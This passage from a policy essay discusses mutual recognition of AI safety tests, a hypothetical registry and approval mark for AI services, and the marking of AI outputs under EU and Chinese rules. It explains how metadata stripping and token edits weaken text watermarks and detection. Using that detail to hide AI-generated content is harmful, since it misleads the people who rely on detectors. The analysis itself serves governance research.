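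A poor standard can also be hard to remove. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) points out that committees typically revise ISO standards only every five years, though they can start sooner. Laboratories that have bought equipment for a test, and companies that have built their procedures around it, also have a reason to defend it.

The opposing argument is that governments won't wait for common tests. The United States finalised its voluntary tests of AI models' hacking abilities weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026). California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory audits, even though lawmakers were still learning what evaluators do (News From The States, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026). If each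 government writes its own test into law, several legislatures will have to change their laws to agree on a common test later.

Both arguments are persuasive, but they concern different parts of a test. Governments could agree now on how to describe and report a test. A common record of the model version, prompts, tools, effort and number of attempts would remain useful when the questions changed. Canada's industry department (ISED) similarly argues in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that informed decisions and oversight require good reporting. For dangerous subjects, governments might have to exchange the full record in confidence, since the details of a test about weapons could help somebody build one.

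The test questions and the scores that trigger action should be easier to revise. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* suggests that a small group of like-minded countries could respond faster and would be best placed to set safety thresholds. The paper also suggests leaving subjects that need broad participation to ISO and IEC, and working with China on matters such as incident response. However, a small group would have less legitimacy in other countries, which might not accept its thresholds.

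Before accepting each other's results, laboratories could all test the same model and measure how far their scores differ. Suppose they usually agree to within 8 points, and a score of 50 would require stronger safeguards. A regulator could then accept a foreign result of 30 with some confidence, but ask for a second test if the result was 47.

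## Applying a registry and mark to frontier AI services

Governments that accept foreign test results still need to know which models another country has approved, and whether the version on sale is the one that country's laboratory tested. The satellite phone scheme of 1997 handled the same problem with letters, a public registry and a mark. Many countries could learn of an approval quickly through a similar scheme for AI. Keeping the approval up to date would be harder than it was for phones, because AI services change far more often.

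### An illustrative registry

This scheme is hypothetical. It copies the satellite design part by part, and the Canadian company from the earlier examples is the first to apply.

Like the satellite scheme, the AI registry has only three *essential requirements*. The company must test its model for an agreed list of severe dangers and keep the risks within the approving country's limits. It must be able to suspend the service in any one country or go back to the previous version. It must report serious incidents to every country where it offers the service. The requirements do not cover price, accuracy or what the model may say about politics.

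On 1 March, the company sends Canada's *approving authority* its test results, a description of its safeguards and a plan for future updates. An outside laboratory repeats the most important tests. The model scores 30 on a test of hacking ability, below the score of 50 at which Canada would require stronger safeguards. The authority approves the model on 29 March.

The next step is *notification*. A satellite phone needed letters from its manufacturer, the network operator and one administration. The AI company makes the model and runs the service, so the registry needs only two letters, one from the company and one from the Canadian authority. Dropping the third letter saves time but removes a check, because a satellite operator could refuse to connect a phone it did not trust.

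The *registry* lists the model on 1 April and asks other countries for their conditions. Three weeks later, the entry shows these answers, which are also invented:

| Country | Answer |
|---|---|
| Japan | Open to everyone, including later versions |
| Brazil | Open if the company names a local contact |
| India | Business customers only, with a review of each version |
| China | Not available to the public without a domestic filing |
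| Kenya | No answer yet |

The company can display the mark on its login page, with a link to the service's registry entry. As with satellite phones, the mark shows one country's approval, not permission everywhere.

#### An update three weeks later

On 22 April, the company has an update ready that lets the model work unsupervised for several hours. The service's name and price will stay the same, but the company's own tests put the hacking score at 47. If laboratories usually agree to within 8 points, a second laboratory might report 55.

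As a compromise, the scheme sets triggers in advance for when an update needs approval. Cancelling the approval after every change would give the company a reason to delay security fixes, and letting the company decide which changes matter would give it a reason to call them minor. An update that raises any agreed score by more than 10 points needs approval before release, while the company records smaller updates in the registry on the same day. The score has risen by 17 points, so customers stay on the old version for now.

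The Canadian authority repeats only the hacking test and gets a score of 52. It tells the company to monitor the service for suspicious use, and approves the update on 6 May. Japanese customers get it immediately, but Indian customers have to wait for a new review. If India takes a month to decide and the company releases a major update every three weeks, each decision will apply to a version that has already been replaced.

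Triggers also miss abilities that nobody tests for. Records of how customers use the model could reveal some of these. According to *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026), the EU's AI Office told developers in July 2026 that analyzing such records can form part of their monitoring after release.

### What could carry the mark

A satellite phone can carry a mark on its casing, and all phones of a given type are the same. For an AI service, a mark could go in several places, including the service's *endpoint*, the internet address to which a customer's software sends requests.

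| Carrier | What the mark could show | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Company | An auditor has checked how it develops and releases models | What a particular model can do |
| Model version | A laboratory has tested this exact version | Later versions, and any filters or tools around the model |
| Service endpoint | An approved model and its safeguards run at this address | Copies on other hosts, and products that customers build |
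| Output | AI produced or altered this text, image, video or recording | Whether anyone has approved the model |

A mark on the company lasts longest but gives the least information about the product. A mark on the model version is closest to the satellite mark, but a customer cannot inspect a remote model and so has to trust the provider about which version is running.

The main mark should probably apply to the endpoint, which includes both the model and its safeguards. A customer's software could check the registry automatically before each session, much as a web browser checks a site's security certificate. The mark could also link to the version's test results and the company's latest audit. But the check would rely on the provider's honesty unless inspectors sometimes tested the live service.

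Resellers could break the link between the customer and the approved endpoint. They are already a concern in China. *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026) describes a case about intermediary services for large models that the country's internet regulator published in September 2026. A Brazilian firm that bought access through such a reseller might receive a different model from the one it paid for, and the mark on the original service would not help it detect the substitution.

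### Marks on outputs

A mark on an output serves people who may never have used the service, such as a voter who sees a fake video. Governments have made more progress with this kind of mark than with the others.

#### The EU's rules

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Organisations that publish deepfakes must label them visibly, but private individuals acting in a purely personal capacity are exempt.

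Systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks. Regulators can now fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for failing to do so, according to Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

*Transparency as Architecture* (2026) warned in March that providers had no harmonised standard for marking outputs. A voluntary code of practice, published in June, now fills part of the gap. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. The Commission planned to publish a list of signatories, which would serve as a small registry of companies but not of approved models. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri point out in *Watermarking* (2026) that following the code does not create a presumption of conformity.

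Under the code, most content should carry two kinds of mark. One is *signed metadata*, information in the file with a digital signature that reveals tampering. The other is a *watermark*, a hidden pattern in the content itself. The code doesn't specify a metadata technology, but IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, concludes that only C2PA fits the description. C2PA is an open standard for recording where content came from and how it was edited.

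Signatories to the code must also offer free detection tools. Fact-checkers currently have to try each company's tool in turn, so the code requires a common solution by 2 February 2027. For example, content could carry a public signpost to the right detector. A registry could use similar signposts to link an output to the service that produced it.

#### What survives copying

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, tested what happens when people share marked files. In September 2026, they used ten AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. Fifteen of the files carried detectable signals of their origin. They then uploaded the files to four social media platforms, but uploaded only the videos to YouTube.

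The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads. Instagram labelled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8. The downloaded posts had lost most of their original signals, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own tools could detect. Only TikTok consistently added its own machine-readable label to the downloaded files.

The experiment was small, and some of the tools may still have been in the grace period. But nobody had edited the files or tried to hide their origin, so the platforms failed on fairly easy cases. In a separate sample of posts on subjects such as war and elections, platforms labelled only 33% of the deepfakes the researchers identified.

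Part of the problem is that the AI Act's duties fall on those who generate or publish the content. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, lists prominent labels as one way for large platforms to reduce risks but does not strictly require them.

Someone who wants to deceive others can also remove the metadata. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that removing it would stop working only if viewers became suspicious of any file without metadata. Cameras and news organisations would then have to mark genuine pictures too.

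#### What survives editing

Text loses its metadata when somebody copies it into an email, so the EU code relies on a watermark alone for free-form texts of more than 200 tokens. A watermarked model uses a secret key to slightly favour some words over others that would fit equally well. In Google's SynthID-Text, which words are favoured generally depends on the previous four tokens. A detector with the key counts the favoured words in the text. Ordinary text contains some by chance, but watermarked text should contain more.

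Each edit damages several of these checks. If someone replaces 10% of the tokens at random, a check survives only if its own token and the four before it are unchanged. The chance of that is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Delbianco and colleagues show that the length needed for detection grows with the inverse square of this figure. A detector that needed 200 tokens of unedited text would therefore need about 570 if 10% of the tokens were replaced, and about 1,860 if 20% were.

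The 200-token limit determines when a company should add a watermark, but a detector may not be able to give a reliable answer at that length. Delbianco and colleagues therefore suggest allowing detectors to report an inconclusive result. The code lets companies restrict access to text detectors, for example to verified experts, as long as the results remain unreliable.

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that new Claude models would add a watermark based on SynthID-Text to all their text, and Google has used SynthID-Text in Gemini since 2024. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) tested the open-source version on two other models. The watermark had no measurable effect on prose quality beyond random variation, but detection was little better than chance on computer code, where a model has fewer suitable words to choose from.

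Anthropic says its watermark survives light editing but not a complete rewrite. Earlier studies of the method support this, but outsiders cannot check the deployed versions. The watermark also doesn't show who wrote the original text, because human writing that Claude has edited carries it too.

Detection may also vary between languages. *Who Gets Flagged?* (2026) notes that neither the EU nor China requires tests for this, so a detector that works well in English could miss marked text or wrongly flag human writing in another language.

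#### China's labels

China has required visible or embedded identifiers on AI-generated text, images, audio and video since September 2025. A year later, Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported that authorities had removed 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against more than 49,000 accounts. The campaign also covered false information, impersonation and vulgar content, so these figures do not measure how many AI-generated posts lacked a label.

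A company could probably put both Chinese and European metadata in the same image file, since the two rules require compatible information about its origin. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) also proposes a shared international database for tracing AI content. This could help investigators follow a fake video across borders, but governments might also use it to trace critics. Nemecek and colleagues warn that a company could identify a text's source by giving each customer a different watermark key, and that outsiders could not detect this.

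### Objections and precedents

#### Rapid updates

The ITU's registry hardly faced the problem of products changing after approval, because satellite phones rarely changed much. Vehicle regulators and Common Criteria certifiers solved it only for changes whose effects engineers can predict, which excludes much AI retraining.

The triggers in the example would help by turning the decision into a measurement, but only for abilities that the tests cover. Governments would also have to revise the triggers quickly. The World Internet Conference observes that international negotiations take years, but AI models change within months or weeks. It would therefore be better to leave the triggers and test questions out of any treaty.

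#### Open-weight models

A developer that publishes a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it works, cannot take them back. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy and remove its safeguards. The satellite scheme does not solve this problem, because it relied on an operator that could disconnect phones. Vehicle approval has a similar gap, since it depends on a manufacturer that can make corrections.

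Software certification offers a partial precedent for handling open-weight models. Red Hat obtained Common Criteria certificates for its version of Linux, an operating system that anyone may copy and alter. The certificates covered Red Hat's product but not altered copies. An AI registry could list each company that hosts an open-weight model, along with that company's safeguards and duties. It could do nothing about a criminal running the model privately, so governments would have to rely on criminal law or on tests before the developer released the weights.

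#### Customers who build on the service

An employer could connect an approved model to its staff records and let it dismiss people, a use nobody had tested. Vehicle rules deal with a simpler version of this problem. An approved headlamp also has to be in the right place on the car, so regulators check its installation separately.

Smart-card certification is a closer precedent. An evaluator of a payment card can rely on the certificate for the chip inside it if the card maker has followed the chip maker's security instructions. The registry could publish similar instructions for an AI model, such as a requirement that a person approve any payment. This approach works if there is a clear boundary between the component and the product built on it, but a customer can change an AI model's role with a prompt of a few sentences. Products that share a component also share its flaws, as happened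 with the fault in Infineon's chips.

#### State security interests

Governments in all three systems put national security ahead of recognition. India still restricts satellite phones. The United States adopted rules in 2025 against connected-car software with links to China or Russia, and the Common Criteria arrangement lets governments refuse certificates for systems that handle classified information.

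These systems survived because governments could opt out. An AI registry could also allow this and publish each country's refusal, so that companies and customers would at least know which countries had refused. But an AI service's test file would be more sensitive than a phone's, and the approving authority might be reluctant to share the details of a hacking test with rivals. Other countries would then have to trust a short summary.

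#### Disagreement on lawful content

Satellite phone regulators avoided this issue by leaving content out of their essential requirements. It hardly arises for cars or firewalls, so none of the precedents offers a solution.

The EU and China share some common ground on AI content. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. China's recent campaign targeted impersonation and content that harms children. Agreement on political speech is much harder, because a filter that China requires could remove material that European users have a right to see.

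The registry can therefore treat content rules as national conditions and leave their enforcement to each country. Critics could fairly object that the mark would then appear on censored services and might make them look more respectable.

#### A false sense of safety

Software certification never fully solved this problem, as Windows 2000's EAL4 certificate showed. The ITU's disclaimer about its satellite mark is little help to someone who sees only the mark. The vehicle E mark probably causes less confusion because regulators and the motor trade use it more than ordinary buyers do.

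Some of the studies that Rijsbosch and colleagues review found that labels on AI content could make people more likely to believe misleading AI content without a label. A registry mark might similarly mislead people by making unregistered services look dangerous, or registered ones look safe for purposes nobody had tested. It would help to use "registered" instead of "safe", show the date and version beside the mark, and remove the mark automatically when an approval expires.

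### Proposals for protocols, authorisation and recognition

Recent proposals would replace different parts of the illustrative scheme. They also require different amounts of trust between regulators.

#### A common file format

*Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a machine-readable "risk manifest" for each AI system. The manifest would record the system's version, intended use, data sources, fairness scores, energy use, known limitations and relevant laws in a standard format. Regulators would still set their own limits, so one country could accept a hiring system with a fairness score of 0.92 and another could reject it, without either asking the company for a new file.

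The model for this is the *software bill of materials*, a list of a program's components that spread largely because the US government demanded it from suppliers. A digital signature would show that nobody had altered the test results, and independent auditors could repeat the tests on the same data, so regulators would not need to trust the developer's claims. They would still have to trust the auditors, because a signature can't show that the original test was fair. Faveri and colleagues also rely on accredited certifiers, who they think could give regulators in different countries the confidence and political cover to accept outside checks.

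The format could reduce paperwork, especially for small companies, but its main measures of bias, energy use and data sources would reveal little about whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Wasi and colleagues propose updating the core format only every few years and adding extensions for faster changes. A test for a new danger from frontier models would presumably belong in an extension, which some countries might not adopt.

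#### A licence for each use

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes approving an AI system for a particular use in a particular jurisdiction. The system would receive scores from 0 to 100 for risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. In high-risk uses, every score would have to reach the local threshold. If the threshold were 70, a hospital system with scores of 85, 80, 75, 90 and 60 would fail because of the 60, even though its average is 78.

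This rule prevents a company from making up for poor records with good performance. However, the paper defines the risk score as the likelihood and severity of harm, and a higher score counts in a system's favour under the rule. The scale would have to be reversed to keep the most dangerous systems from passing most easily.

Regulators would not need to trust each other much at first, because each could apply its own thresholds to the same evidence. Saparning predicts that insurers will enforce the system before governments do, and that countries will begin recognising each other's certificates only from 2029. The plan assumes, however, that everyone trusts whoever calculates the scores. According to Saparning, that role would bring a lasting commercial advantage, which gives regulators a good reason not to leave it to one private company.

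#### Recognition between major powers

The World Internet Conference asks major economies to start accepting each other's tests and certificates for high-risk uses of AI. Countries would also review safety standards regularly and build common testing platforms, within a system centred on the United Nations. This could save the most repeated work, but it requires the United States and China to trust each other's laboratories and regulators. The report names geopolitical rivalry as an obstacle, and common platforms would remove only the technical reasons for distrust.

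The April update shows how the proposals differ. Under Wasi and colleagues' proposal, the company would publish a new manifest with the hacking score of 47, and each country would decide what to do. Under Saparning's system, authorities could suspend certificates for uses that no longer fit their approved scope after the update. Under the World Internet Conference's plan, every participating country could accept the result of Canada's second test. Japan might do so within a day, but China would first have to be willing to rely on a Canadian laboratory.
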